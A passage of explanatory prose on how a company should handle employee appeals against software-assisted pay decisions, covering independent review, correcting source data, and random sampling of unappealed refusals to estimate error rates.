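The reviewer should be someone who didn't make the original decision but has the authority to change it. The reviewer should read Ana's account and the evidence before seeing the score or the first decision, since people who see a recommendation first tend to follow it. If the appeal succeeds, the company also has to correct the source data, or the software may repeat the mistake next month. The company should then check other employees' records for the same error. If a payroll fault gave Ana the wrong date, it probably affected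 colleagues who never appealed.

The number of appeals is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. Suppose managers refuse 60 pay reviews, six people appeal and three succeed. The share of all 60 refusals that were wrong may be lower than half, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Some of the other 54 refusals may also have been wrong, since some people may not have appealed for fear of annoying their manager. HR can find out more by picking ten of those 54 at random and reviewing them in the same way as the appeals.
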